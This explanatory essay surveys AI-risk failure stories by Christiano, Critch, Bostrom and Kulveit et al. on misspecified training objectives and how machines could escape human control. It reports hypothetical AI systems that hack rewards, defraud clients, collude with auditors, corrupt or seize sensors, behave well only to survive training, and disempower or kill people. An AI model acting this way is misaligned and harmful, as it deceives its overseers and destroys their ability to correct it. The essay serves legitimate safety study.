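# Outer alignment failure stories: how a misspecified objective could lead to catastrophe, and where humans could intervene

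## What outer alignment means and what a failure story is for

An outer alignment failure story is a step-by-step scenario in which AI systems do what their developers trained them to do but cause a catastrophe because the training rewarded the wrong thing. AI risk researchers write these stories to test whether an abstract worry still makes sense when spelled out. Paul Christiano, who had previously led OpenAI's language-model alignment team, wrote a much-discussed one, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), about machines that learn to make things look good to the people who judge them.

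### How a score parts from the goal

Most modern AI systems learn from a score. Developers start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, and let it attempt a task. A scoring rule assigns a number to the attempt. An algorithm then shifts the values slightly, so that whatever scored well becomes more likely next time. After a great many rounds the network is good at raising the score, which is its training objective. (Developers speak of a "reward" when higher is better and a "loss" when lower is better.)

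Developers can easily write a scoring rule for chess, because the goal is to win. For most work nobody can write such a rule, so developers use something they can measure instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, people rate a system's outputs and a second model learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the system to produce outputs that the second model predicts people will rate highly.

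A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. Suppose a city wants less crime, so it puts an AI system in charge of policing and trains it to reduce the number of reported crimes. If there are 1,000 crimes a year and victims report 60% of them, the count starts at 600. The system could halve that count by preventing 500 crimes, or by making reporting so slow or frightening that victims report only 30% of the same 1,000. Both results get the same score under the training objective. Reported crime may be a good enough guide to actual crime while the system controls only patrols, but it becomes unreliable once the system can also affect reporting. Researchers have studied this pattern in formal models.

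Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, call a reward misspecified to the extent that it fails to match its designer's actual preferences. They use "reward hacking" to mean scoring well by exploiting the mismatch. In one of their examples, from a 2017 experiment, human supervisors watching through a camera trained a system to grab a ball with a claw. The system learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp, so the supervisors rewarded it.

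A second camera would presumably have exposed that trick. Ngo and colleagues expect the problem to get harder as systems learn more about their own situation, because a system that can predict what its supervisors will notice can limit its misbehaviour to what they will miss. Penalising the misbehaviour that supervisors catch may then teach the system to misbehave more subtly. This argument is about future systems, and it comes from a position paper that analyses existing findings and reports few new ones.

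### Outer, inner and intent alignment

Outer alignment is the degree to which the training objective rewards the behaviour people want. In the claw experiment, outer alignment was poor because the supervisors highly rated a claw that held nothing.

Inner alignment is the degree to which the goal a system acquires matches its training objective, and it can fail even when the objective is sound. Ngo and colleagues describe a toy environment in which an agent earned reward for opening boxes and needed one key per box. There were more boxes than keys during training, so collecting every key made sense. When testing reversed this, the agent still collected keys skilfully, even though most of them were now useless.

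We can tell the two cases apart by how the training objective would have scored the bad behaviour. The objective was at fault for the misplaced claw, which scored well, but the surplus keys earned nothing, so that fault lay in what the agent had learned.

Christiano's own work mostly uses a different idea, intent alignment. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) he calls an AI system A aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." The definition concerns motive, not skill. An assistant that buys apples because it believes H likes them, when H actually prefers oranges, has made a mistake but is still aligned. An assistant that knew H preferred oranges but bought apples to get a better rating would be misaligned, however competent it was.

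Christiano concedes that this definition is extremely imprecise. It is unclear how to apply a word like "trying" to a neural network, and "what H wants" is even more problematic. He also warns against inferring a system's motives from its training objective. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but hardly anyone tries to maximise it.

### A disputed distinction

Christiano has said that he has no precise definition of outer or inner alignment and considers both even less well defined than intent alignment. As he uses the term, outer alignment is a step in one plan for building safe AI, in which developers find an objective that captures what people want and then build a system that adopts it. Developers have built most systems without such a plan, and asking which part of a failure in those systems was "outer" may be pointless. Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce the terminology,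 later wrote that the biggest mistake behind it was the assumption that this plan is the right way to build an aligned model.

Alex Turner, then at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, wants to drop the distinction for most purposes. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), he imagines developers who want an AI system to make diamonds. They build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan will yield, and they train the system to find plans with high grades. If inner alignment succeeds completely, the system cares about grades, and it cares about diamonds only while making them is the best way to get a high grade. A capable system will therefore look for plans that fool the grader, and Turner is 95% confident that such plans exist for objectives of this kind. The developers need a grader that a superintelligence cannot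 fool, which he thinks is harder than the alignment problem they set out to solve.

He adds that the task, taken literally, is impossible. Any grader has to run on a physical machine, and a system with enough influence over the world can alter that machine to raise its own grade. Penalties for tampering do not help much, because the system incurs them only briefly and then receives inflated grades indefinitely.

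Turner prefers to treat reward as a chisel, a tool that shapes the network but need not resemble the intended result. For example, a trainer teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs gives it a treat when it first lifts its front paws, even though lifted paws are not the goal. As further evidence, Turner argues that human values themselves arose through failures of inner alignment, since a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is not maximising any signal in his brain's reward circuitry. He makes an exception for tasks like chess, where the whole board is visible and a clear rule determines who has won.

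This is a strong argument against any plan that relies on a grader nobody can fool, but it gives less reason to think the risk is low. If the score does not determine what a network ends up pursuing, developers know less about their systems than they thought. Turner himself regards predicting how a trained system will generalise as the central unsolved problem.

Turner's criticism mainly affects how plausible outer alignment failure stories are. These stories depend on the assumption that systems end up pursuing their training objective or some natural extension of it, and Turner gives reasons to doubt this. Christiano acknowledges the assumption, writing that inner alignment turns out to be a surprisingly small problem in his story.

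The distinction is still useful for sorting stories, because different faults call for different remedies. If the objective is at fault, people can measure more things or judge them differently. If a system has picked up some unrelated goal and behaves well only until it has enough power, better measurement may reveal nothing, because there is no bad behavior to detect yet. Christiano makes a similar point about variants of his own story. With such systems, failure would usually come somewhat earlier and extra sensors would do much less to prevent it, although he thinks there would be more technical options for avoiding it.

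### From one superintelligence to a world full of machines

In an older story, which many people know from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), one organisation in a world much like today's trains a single system on a crude objective such as maximising production. The system's abilities jump within a very short time, perhaps because it improves its own design, until it outperforms people at everything. It pursues production faithfully, so the failure is one of outer alignment. It probably understands that its makers did not want the whole planet turned over to factories, but its objective gives their wishes no weight. After its release, nobody can stop it, including governments, customers and rival firms, because it can foresee any attempt and has every reason to prevent one. Only decisions made before the release can affect the outcome.

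In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano accepts that a single scheming system is possible but thinks the more likely danger is a world in which very few people understand the most important domains. He had described that world in an interview with Filan (2021) for the podcast AXRP. Machines there do almost all the important cognitive work, as if every person had ten bad employees. He compared humanity to a very rich man who gives his subordinates instructions, finds that nothing ever comes of them, and can never work out whom to hold responsible.

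Unlike the older story, a slower story of this kind has to explain why people don't stop the catastrophe, since they have time to react. The explanations draw on four ideas.

- **Takeoff speed** is how quickly AI goes from economically important to far beyond human ability. Christiano told Filan that he expected one to five years between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete; he thought Eliezer Yudkowsky, a more pessimistic researcher, might say one month.
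- **Competitive pressure** is the cost of holding back while rivals continue to deploy AI. If machines are by far the most efficient way to get things done, a firm or an army that gives them up alone falls behind, even if everyone would prefer to slow down together.
- **A warning shot** is a small or medium accident that reveals a danger before it becomes catastrophic. In the policing example, it might be a newspaper's discovery that thousands of complaints had vanished.
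- **The point of no return** is the stage after which people can no longer regain control. They may not notice it. Christiano imagined 10 billion humans alongside 100 billion human-level AI systems: by the time people conclude that things are going badly, the systems may already hold the machinery with which people could have chosen differently.

### What a story can establish

The claim that AI might escape human control is hard to test by argument because each listener fills in different details. A failure story has to specify them. If each step follows from the last and nobody behaves absurdly, the story shows that at least one path to catastrophe is coherent, which is enough to rebut the claim that none exists.

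A failure story also makes its assumptions explicit, so a critic can reject one and see what is left. Christiano ends his story with a list of ways to change it. He centred it on a takeoff of about three years, which feels a bit fast to him. He thinks a much faster takeoff would make the story much scarier, and a much slower one would make it significantly less so, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems. He doubts that society would be as competent and unified as it is in the story, and thinks things would likely become a complete mess much earlier. He presents the story as the latest in a series of gradually improving attempts and expects it to change again.

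A story cannot establish how likely a failure is. Christiano placed his at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile of his expectations on three counts: alignment is harder than he expects, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. These are not independent, since hard alignment makes a bad outcome more likely and a competent society makes it less likely. If they were, the chance of a world at least that far from his expectations on all three would be between one in 1,000 and one in 125. The calculation is therefore useful mainly for showing how little the story resembles a forecast. Each step added to a story also gives critics more to examine and makes it less likely that events will follow exactly that course.

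He separately estimated the overall risk, telling Filan that failure to align AI makes humanity's future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation. This figure already allows for the chance that alignment succeeds, and it covers every way alignment could fail, including many that resemble neither his story nor Bostrom's. So a reader who doesn't believe one step of a story has good reason to discount the paths that depend on that step, but little reason to discount the others.

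## A story told step by step: machines trained to make things look good

Christiano narrates his story as "we", from inside a society that does most things right. People notice frauds, punish them and build better checks. Most of the story is about how those checks gradually become uninformative. The story came two years after his essay *What failure looks like* (2019). He had set the draft aside for a few months, and posted it when "Production Web", a similar story by the researcher Andrew Critch, reminded him of it.

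### The boom

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* begins with machine learning systems taking over factories, warehouses, shipping and construction. The systems help write code, design robots, and invest money based on other systems' forecasts and audits. They also design and test new AI systems and order the computing clusters to run them. Investors can't tell whether they are in a bubble, but they can see huge solar farms going up and are afraid of missing out. American defence officials have no idea what a war would now look like. Their priority is to keep the American boom going as fast as China's, because falling even a few years behind might make the United States irrelevant.

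At this stage developers can still train a system to produce factory designs that look good to people, which is a reasonable test while people understand factories. An engineer who sees that a plan cuts corners can give it a low rating, however profitable it is expected to be. But the designs soon become too complicated for anyone to know exactly what the robots in a factory are doing or how a design trades quality against cost. The case for an investment rests on strange claims about where the economy will be in six months, and generals can't picture a battle in which each side tries to shoot down billions of drones.

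So people reward a system for measured outcomes without understanding the actions that produced them. They reward the investment adviser when the account balance rises, the factory when its products sell, and the drones when American cities come through war games safely. In his 2023 talk, Christiano said that a network trained this way may come to consider many possible actions and choose whichever will lead to the best score.

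Whether people will lose track to this extent is disputed. Some early readers objected that today's technology is also very complex, yet somebody understands how each layer works. They argued that an AI designer would have no reason to hide a gun in a car's steering wheel, since it would add weight and cost. Christiano agreed that this was the key question. He replied that reports on performance and cost do provide a kind of understanding, but that this kind scares him because people can learn little from it about risks that build up across a whole system. He added that pressure to reduce near misses might even turn them into catastrophes.

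### The first frauds

Results turn out to be easy to fake. One adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and the client discovers this only when he tries to withdraw. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and reports an excellent fourth quarter with no actual revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because corrupted communications make everything there look fine.

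All of these systems did what people had rewarded. The balance, the report and the messages looked good when somebody scored them. Christiano counts the behaviour as misalignment because the adviser and the factory could foresee that their customers would be unhappy when they found out several months later, and went ahead anyway. A merely incompetent adviser might have bought into the same scheme without recognising what it was.

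The frauds are warning shots, and people respond to them. Regulators shut the fund down, although clients with bad AI advisers still lose a lot of money. Developers then change the scoring so that a fraud discovered later counts heavily against the adviser. The systems have enough records of past frauds to learn what people will eventually recognise as fraud. The army stops relying on messages from the city and adds satellites and other indicators. Christiano writes that none of this is hard.

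### The factory through several repairs

The factory example best shows what these repairs achieve. Christiano describes the repairs themselves, and the loopholes in the table's last column follow from how each repair works.

| Repair | What now scores well | Cheating that no longer pays | Cheating that would still pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A good quarterly report | None | Colluding with the auditors |
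| Corrected figures and a large penalty | A good report that nobody later corrects | Fraud that soon comes to light | Fraud that stays hidden |
| Audits of the auditors, cameras in their offices, recordings of their email | A good report and auditors who appear independent | Threats or bribes that leave a trace | Influence that leaves no trace on camera or in email |
| Hundreds of sensors, and AI systems that predict their readings | A good report with nothing suspicious on any sensor, now or next year | Tampering with one sensor or link | Corrupting the whole network and stopping anyone from correcting the record |

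To use invented numbers, suppose the factory earns $100 million but can report $150 million by colluding with its auditors. If people uncover the fraud, they replace the false figure with the true one and subtract a penalty of 100, which leaves a score of zero. If the probability of discovery is *p*, fraud scores 150(1 − *p*) on average and honesty scores 100, so fraud scores higher whenever *p* is below one third. Doubling the penalty lowers that threshold to one fifth.

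Extra auditors and cameras raise *p* for every kind of fraud that somebody has thought of, so they make the factory more honest in practice. But a fraud with no chance of discovery still earns 150, however large the penalty. These fixes let people measure more, but the factory still seeks a record that people will score highly.

Penalties might instead teach honesty. In Christiano's example, a system disables a server and gets a low score for it. Training on that episode could produce a system that leaves servers alone, or one that makes sure nobody can ever record the low score. Either would avoid the penalty, and he considers it very unclear which one training would produce. His story assumes that training doesn't produce honesty.

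In the interview with Filan, he compared these systems to an employee who cares only about performance reviews. Such an employee can do a lot of good work. If the employee fools his manager one week and she finds out the next, she can start judging him on whether his work still looks good a month later. That fixes the problem, and a longer review period will fix the next one. The remaining problems take longer to surface, or are more elaborate, than any she has seen.

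Filan asked why people would adopt a fix that predictably leaves the worst danger in place. Christiano answered that the fix may not look silly at the time. Suppose the employee cares about his reviews over the next five years. He has never done anything bad, and any harm he could do would seem certain to come out in that time. Whether some worse action would escape every review is a difficult empirical question, and people may still not have settled it when the disaster comes.

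### Safety that nobody understands

People strengthen their checks, but the economy outgrows them. Automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories. New industrial centres appear in thinly populated regions and supply construction projects that are several steps removed from any human use. Chief executives decide what to delegate to AI, but they sound as if they understand their companies only because AI assistants give them talking points. Even the army's commanders no longer understand the army.

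Many people find this frightening. They could still shut everything down, or leave the new factories idle while experts work out what is going on. But a country that did this alone would become militarily irrelevant, and its own AI systems can forecast accurately what would happen if it stopped and China didn't. Meanwhile, people are getting beautiful new homes and excellent products, and nobody can say exactly what the harm is.

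Next, it becomes possible for a drone to do serious damage that no one can trace to a legally responsible person, and a city without automated defences would be open to theft, kidnapping and extortion. Before it gets that bad, governments bring in rules that make attacks easier to trace, using many more cameras and some complicated bookkeeping, so that somebody has to answer for the damage a drone causes. In effect, Christiano writes, the harm now feeds back into the reward of every AI system in the world. Systems leave people alone because harming them predictably leads to a penalty.

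The rules work by every test that people can apply. Cities are safe, and people can tell that the treaties between states are at least partly effective because nobody is dying. But they can't tell how the rules or the treaties work. AI systems run the surveillance, enforce the law and keep inventories of everyone who could build a lethal drone. People still have one kind of control over new rules, because they can tell whether a proposal would make the United States less competitive, and they strongly prefer proposals that wouldn't. That preference presumably counts against any rule that would slow the economy enough for people to understand it again.

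The regulations that protect people also make them more dependent on machines. During the early frauds, a person could look at the bank account or talk to the auditor. Now machines have built the sensors and the communications network, and they maintain the system that is supposed to stop anyone from raising a private army. All of these machines are rewarded as long as no problem is reported.

### When every alarm sounds alike

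For a time, AI watchdogs make up for what people no longer understand by explaining why a particular change might cause trouble later, and people act on the warnings. But developers train the watchdogs to tell people what is scary, so they will always find something. As the world becomes harder to follow, people lose the ability to tell real warnings from bogus ones, and eventually they stop reacting.

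Investigations have the same problem. Ordinary AI auditors report no problems. Auditors trained to be more sceptical always report one, but say they can't demonstrate it in a way people would understand. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 factories are secretly making weapons. An auditor that flags nine of them along with 99 harmless ones gives inspectors 108 places to visit, and one visit in 12 will uncover a real case. An auditor that flags all 1,000, or none, doesn't help inspectors choose where to look. Inspectors can still take a factory apart, but they find masses of robots and components they don't understand. They can follow a machine along the supply chain and never learn what it is for.

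Christiano accepts that a security system could earn a large reward by exposing the plot if people could follow its explanation, since they would be training systems to explain risks to them. The plot therefore has to consist of steps that don't look clearly bad even after somebody has pointed out every catch. It might involve tiny machines that behave in complicated ways, or interacting computer systems that people could not practically simulate.

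He considers this one of the big ways the story is more pessimistic than he is. He expects events to become that hard to understand eventually, but he thinks it more likely that AI would by then have had enough time to solve alignment or help people reach a safer political arrangement.

### Why there is no large disaster before the end

Christiano says the checks in this story leave basically no chance of a visible catastrophe. AI systems predict what the sensors will show and avoid actions that would lead to a bad report. If a group of machines tried to grab power and then did something terrible on camera, the forecasts would show it and people would stop the attempt. But the forecasts don't protect against harm that leaves the sensor readings normal. This hardly mattered at first, because people understood what was going on around them and little could go wrong without somebody reporting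 it.

The small frauds disappear for a similar reason. Christiano described a range of cheating that starts with flattering the person who gives the score. A system might also write code that breaks the tests meant to check it, create false logs to hide errors, or take over a server so that nobody can investigate remotely. At the extreme, AI systems together disempower humanity so that nobody can go back and lower the score. If people would eventually discover every lesser trick, a system that understands this and wants to avoid a low score would use none of them, and neither would an honest system. Christiano therefore thought it fairly likely that people would not see cheating grow steadily worse.

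An absence of fraud is then weak evidence that the machines are safe, but there may still be other evidence of the danger. Christiano said that if the problem is real, researchers have a very good chance of demonstrating it fairly convincingly in the laboratory, and he also expected some crazy behaviour in ordinary use. He had told Filan that he wasn't very convinced by arguments that the problem would be totally unobservable. He worried that people would explain the evidence away, or fix the particular fault and conclude that the problem was over.

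### The seizure of the sensors

In the end, the systems for detecting problems fail completely, and no report shows it. Machines insert security flaws into some sensors, physically destroy others too fast for anyone to notice easily, and disrupt communications. They seize data centres and replace the training data with "images of optimal news forever", so everything is now perfect by the measure people used to train them. They stop or kill the people who try to intervene.

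This is the fraud from the factory example without the risk of being caught. An AI system that deceives people for a year risks a penalty when they find out. Christiano explained to Filan that systems can avoid that penalty by making the deception irreversible. People might never learn the truth, or might learn it only after they have lost control of the performance reviews.

The machines in Christiano's story compete all the time, mostly in ordinary ways, such as running marketing for rival fast-food chains, and he doesn't think they are on the same team. They still act together because a world in which people are permanently deceived is good for many of them at once. He has no firm view on whether they would need to coordinate explicitly.

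In the 2023 talk, Christiano compared the situation to a revolt or a coup. As long as most systems obey, any system that rebels can expect the others to crush it. Once enough of them seem likely to join in, rebelling becomes a reasonable strategy for the rest. A war could trigger the change by making it harder for people to notice and correct strange behaviour. A few systems misbehaving could also trigger it, if that made a successful takeover look more likely to the others.

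The story doesn't specify whether people end up dead or powerless. Christiano has since said that the machines would most likely kill people incidentally while hijacking the sensors, or spend a negligible share of their resources on keeping them alive and happy but without power.

Experts who study these risks are not surprised by the catastrophe. They had no method for building better sensors. People could use existing sensors to help design new ones, but every design had to score well on something they could already measure. To measure anything more, people had to come up with new ideas themselves or recognise a true warning. That had always been slow, and by the end it is far too slow to keep up with the automated economy.

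### The settings Christiano chose

Christiano sets his story in an unusually competent society, which makes the argument more interesting because readers can't blame the catastrophe on carelessness. In the messier version he chose not to write, people yell at each other while AI systems commit widespread fraud and theft, until the institutions that should correct this break down and civilisation collapses.

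The story ends worse than he expects reality to, mainly because the people in it make so little progress on the problem. He thinks future people would have a long time to work on it, measured by how much happens rather than by the calendar.

The story takes three years to go from a world that is "kind of weird" to the singularity, the point at which AI-driven change becomes too fast for people to follow. He guesses that it would take between three and 30 years, depending largely on where "kind of weird" begins. The timing depends on politics as well as technology. Rivalry between the United States and China could force very rapid adoption, and regulation could decide whether companies can build remote factories that people only pretend to understand.

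He also assumes that machine learning works so well over long periods that nobody can stay competitive without it. The same ability makes the systems dangerous, because a system that can plan a factory's next few years can also learn to gain control over whoever scores it. He doesn't think it matters much whether the systems do this by explicit planning.

### Systems with other goals

The machines in the story keep trying to make things look good to people, even in situations very unlike their training. Christiano considers this somewhat improbable and one of the least realistic parts of the story. He describes two other kinds of goal that the same training might produce.

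An AI system might value its own reward record. Christiano gave Filan the example of a system that runs a warehouse's deliveries from a data centre. Months after a delivery, the figures on how well it went may return to the data centre as training data. If the system cares only about those figures, it needs to control only its own computers and the data that enters them, and doesn't have to fool every camera in the world.

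A system might also behave well only to survive training. For example, a system that wants paperclips might deliver parcels on time because good scores make developers more likely to keep it as it is. Once it has enough power to do something else, it doesn't need to falsify delivery figures and only has to stop people from taking back the data centre. Christiano told Filan that this was "radically more speculative" than the reward-record case, and also more brutally catastrophic. By the time of his 2023 talk, he considered both plausible and put the probability of outcomes of this kind at tens of percent, short of very likely.

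Systems of either kind would usually break free before people had built the main story's enormous sensor network, so Christiano expects some researchers, for instance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (where Yudkowsky works), to find his ending extremely implausible. He tells it anyway because he is interested in outer alignment and a story without pretence is simpler.

He also thinks the stories overlap, because people who understood their machines well enough to survive the version he wrote would have roughly the understanding they need to prevent treachery. He makes an exception for a failure that cascades through all of civilisation's AI systems, which might require further technical work.

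### What the story leaves out

The story includes war games but no real war. Christiano says this is mostly because there hasn't been a major war for decades, and that one could still break out before the changes speed up. AI-driven propaganda also doesn't drive people mad, because Christiano assumes that their own AI systems are still aligned enough to protect them and that most people never encounter the worst material.

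The largest omission is alignment research, which makes up most of the effort that might prevent the story's ending. Christiano says that people in this world would put a huge amount of work into alignment, helped by powerful AI assistants, and that he hasn't covered this at all. He told Filan that he expects most alignment work to happen inside the giant projects that build the most advanced AI, and that AI systems will be doing almost all of it before the end.

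One reader asked why the researchers in the story don't use AI to improve alignment, for example by having systems debate and criticise one another's proposals. Christiano answered that developers in the story already train their systems with methods like these, or with better ones invented by then, and that it isn't clear any of them changes the main course of events. He doesn't describe how the methods fail, but he says there is a reasonable chance that alignment "just isn't very tractable", and that a lot depends on how well people can use AI for the research and whether they recognise good ideas in time. A reader who expects AI to be good at alignment research could accept every step up to the watchdogs and still reject the ending.

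## How the stories are built: what changes from one to the next

Christiano's story has a three-year takeoff, an unusually competent society and machines whose goal is to look good. Other writers have made different assumptions, and so did Christiano in 2019. Comparing the stories shows which parts of an ending depend on which assumptions.

### Losing control without a coup

In Part 1 of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, which has no takeover scene, firms and governments gradually hand AI systems more of their work, including policing, logistics and management. They train the systems on things they can measure, such as reported crimes, reported life satisfaction and wealth on paper. The systems become very good at improving these figures, which slowly stop reflecting safety, good lives and real control over resources. Some people point out the danger, but the systems make money and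 there are few visible disasters to support the warnings.

People don't lose control on any particular day. The machines' goals gradually count for more in decisions about the future, and human goals count for less. People may well survive, in a world that resembles the present one except that machines with crude objectives have replaced today's corporations and states. (Part 2 is about inner alignment. Systems there pick up some unrelated goal, such as not being shut down, and behave well until a war or another crisis gives them an opening.)

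The ending of part 1 sounds mild partly because Christiano stopped the story early. He explained in the comments that he was describing the last period in which people could still have acted, and that this period might be short. He doubted that anyone would care much what happened in 2048 if machines had built a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's whole energy output, by 2050.

### The Production Web

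*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) begins with office software. Technology companies sell assistants that read a firm's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find they can let the software run their staff directly, and firms that don't automate fall behind. Firms in materials, construction and utilities that are mostly automated start trading with one another and form a "production web" that needs nothing from firms outside it. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the human workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

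Each company roughly maximises production in its own industry. Goods are so plentiful and cheap that nobody can persuade a court that the companies have done any harm. Human banks are too slow for the companies, so they switch to digital currencies, and auditors can no longer trace their transactions. By the time people agree that the companies are pursuing the wrong goal, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which their machines don't need.

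Critch retells the story with small changes, but humanity dies out in every version. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports on how the companies' spending benefits society. Some countries ask for less to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance.

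Critch calls what stays the same a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it recovers from interference, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't depend on who carries out which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Someone may wander off and rejoin, and different people may lead, but the group still gets there. It can be easier to talk the whole group out of going than just one person. In the Production Web, the process is competition to produce more, faster. Critch therefore doubts that aligning or shutting down one AI system or one company would be enough.

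His variations show only that the ending stays the same when the order of automation or the banks' behavior changes. They all assume that governments eventually fall behind the companies. If regulators could keep up by using similar software, the ending might change.

The fast version takes little more than a year. On day 1 a company called CoinMart releases free bargaining software to promote its new digital currency. Developers use it to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), programs that broker deals over the internet and keep a share of the profit. There are five by day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 90 many of them can predict human institutions, including the stock market, extremely reliably. Some run anonymous news sites and leak true information that makes companies more willing to deal with the DAOs. By day 150 the DAOs have arrangements with almost every major company.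 One DAO gives away houses, 10,000 a day at first and 100,000 a day by the end of the year. This pushes house prices down, so many existing homeowners get free cars and yachts to keep them from pressing for regulation.

In the second year, three DAOs start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until its materials run out. If the materials never ran out, one factory would become six after a day and about 60 million after ten days. The DAOs divide the planet into three sectors to avoid fighting each other, and people run short of the same resources as before.

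### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if AI systems never join forces to seize power. They observe that economies, states and cultures mostly serve people today, though far from perfectly. People steer these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. The institutions also depend on human work and thought, which gives them a reason to keep people alive and reasonably content. The paper's central claim is that people underestimate how much this dependence matters because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

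In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century. People get the money they spend mainly by working. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, wages shrink, and so does the spending that gave firms a reason to care what people like. Firms that keep people in charge of decisions lose business to firms that don't. Even before AI can do a job, people may stop training for it, which makes the switch to AI more likely.

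Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, machines and their activities come to account for most of the economy, though rapid growth could hide this. To use invented numbers, if an economy grows from 100 to 1,000 while the share that people control falls from 90% to 20%, people have 200 instead of 90. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs.

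Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might struggle to use the state to protect their place in the economy, because companies that profit from automation would spend some of their growing wealth on influencing policy and public opinion. Governments would also have less reason to listen to citizens once taxes on AI profits could fund them.

This story stretches the idea of an outer alignment failure, because each AI system could do exactly what its owner wants and the fault would lie in what markets and states reward. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough. Their argument assumes less about machines' goals than Christiano's does, but more about economics. AI would have to replace human labour in nearly all kinds of work, whereas earlier machines left people free to move into more complex jobs. Governments would also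 have to fail to carry out an unprecedented redistribution of the proceeds.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) breaks such a scenario into properties that a writer could change one at a time. The harm is unintentional, comes from many agents, and grows unevenly, while the AI's competence can vary. In the paper's flowchart, AI displaces workers until they can't afford to live. Most of the protection therefore has to come after the technology exists, from managing how society adopts it and making sure people's needs are met.

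### The training objective as a window

AI safety researchers who compared several takeover stories in 2021 described the training objective as a "sensory window" through which a system sees the world. The window might include a huge set of camera feeds, figures such as GDP and unemployment, and people's judgments of all this. Training favours systems that make the view through the window look good, and nothing outside it affects the score.

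The stories differ in how much the systems' objectives measure. The objectives are broadest in Part 1 of *What failure looks like*, where they would capture most harms that people care about, so the systems avoid those harms. The objectives in Christiano's 2021 story are somewhat narrower. In the Production Web, they measure little except output, and human approval doesn't count at all.

The point of no return comes earlier when the objective measures less of the world. In part 1, killing everyone would lower a system's score unless it hid the deaths, which would take enormous ability. The 2021 comparison gave roughly even odds that some people would be left alone. In Christiano's later story, the measurements are easier to fake, so less capable machines can take control. The companies in the Production Web have nothing to fake and need only enough power to stop people from interfering.

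It also produces more warning shots. For example, training gives a factory rewarded only for output no reason to avoid poisoning a river, but the people who drink from the river will notice. Expecting more warnings assumes that firms deploy systems before the systems can foresee that an accident would get them shut down. That is plausible, since firms want to sell a product as soon as it is profitable. If AI could plan years ahead from the start, it might wait to cause harm, and people would get very few warnings.

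The more warning shots a story has, the harder it is to explain why people carry on despite them. If people have seen a dozen poisoned rivers instead of one, they need a stronger reason to keep building factories. The Production Web has more warning shots than part 1, so it needs stronger competitive pressure.

The ranking of the stories is an interpretation, although Christiano gave feedback on it. By the end of his 2021 story, people have hundreds of sensors on a single factory, so their view of it is narrow only compared with the machines' ability to fake what the sensors show. Two stories are easiest to compare when the machines are equally capable in both and only the objective changes.

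### What fast and slow stories have to explain

A story like Bostrom's has to assume extraordinary ability, because one system starts with almost nothing and defeats everyone. In a slow story, people give the machines factories, drones and money. The machines then need much less ability to take over, and in part 1 of *What failure looks like* the catastrophe happens without a takeover. In a slow story, it is harder to explain why people keep deploying AI for years.

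One explanation is that profits and military advantages come early, while much of the harm comes later and falls on other people. The systems' owners may also become rich enough to weaken regulation. The situation may also be ambiguous, because everything people can easily measure is improving and the systems have not yet done anything alarming.

History has examples of both caution and delay. The United States and the Soviet Union fought some wars without using nuclear weapons, even though the weapons might have given them a temporary advantage. The first calculations about greenhouse gases date from 1896, governments took up the issue in the late 1960s, and scientists began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, yet emissions remain a problem. Nuclear war would do obvious damage almost at once, including to whoever started it. AI is more like fossil fuels if its benefits come well before the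 damage and the people who profit don't suffer most of the harm. The fossil fuel comparison makes part 1 easier to believe than the Production Web, in which people keep going for years despite clear signs that they are losing control.

How capable a system must be to take over is also uncertain. Even a system that has to defeat the whole world might not need a large share of the world's wealth, weapons or computing power first. Hitler had almost no wealth or weapons in 1920, but twenty years later he controlled a significant share of the world's resources.

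### When repairs work for a while

A story's "hackability" is how far people can correct misbehaviour with case-by-case fixes, such as an extra sensor or a new penalty. They have to notice the fault and then find a fix that works.

If such fixes always work, there is no catastrophe, and if they never work, repeated early accidents may well lead people to stop deploying AI until they understand it better. The most dangerous case may be in between, where fixes work on weaker systems, people gain confidence and delegate more, and the fixes then fail on systems too powerful to remove. The factory and its auditors in Christiano's 2021 story follow this pattern.

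It is less clear that repeated failure would lead people to stop. Disasters can also destroy the infrastructure and trust people would need to agree on a halt.

| Story | What the systems pursue | Ability needed to take over | Pressure to keep deploying | Hackability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's superintelligence | A crude goal such as production | Enough to defeat everyone from almost nothing | Matters little after release | Irrelevant, as there is no time for fixes |
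| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | Measures chosen by people | None, as people hand over control | Strong | Moderate |
| Christiano's 2021 story | Looking good to human judges | Enough to seize the sensors from inside the economy | Strong enough to outlast small disasters | Lower than in part 1 |
| Production Web | Output | Enough to resist people from inside the economy | Very strong | Moderate, but people put less effort into fixes |
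| Production Web, fast version | Production and exchange | Enough to resist people after some months of building | Strong | Possibly high, but there is little time |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Whatever owners, markets and states reward | None | Strong | Fixing individual systems is not enough |

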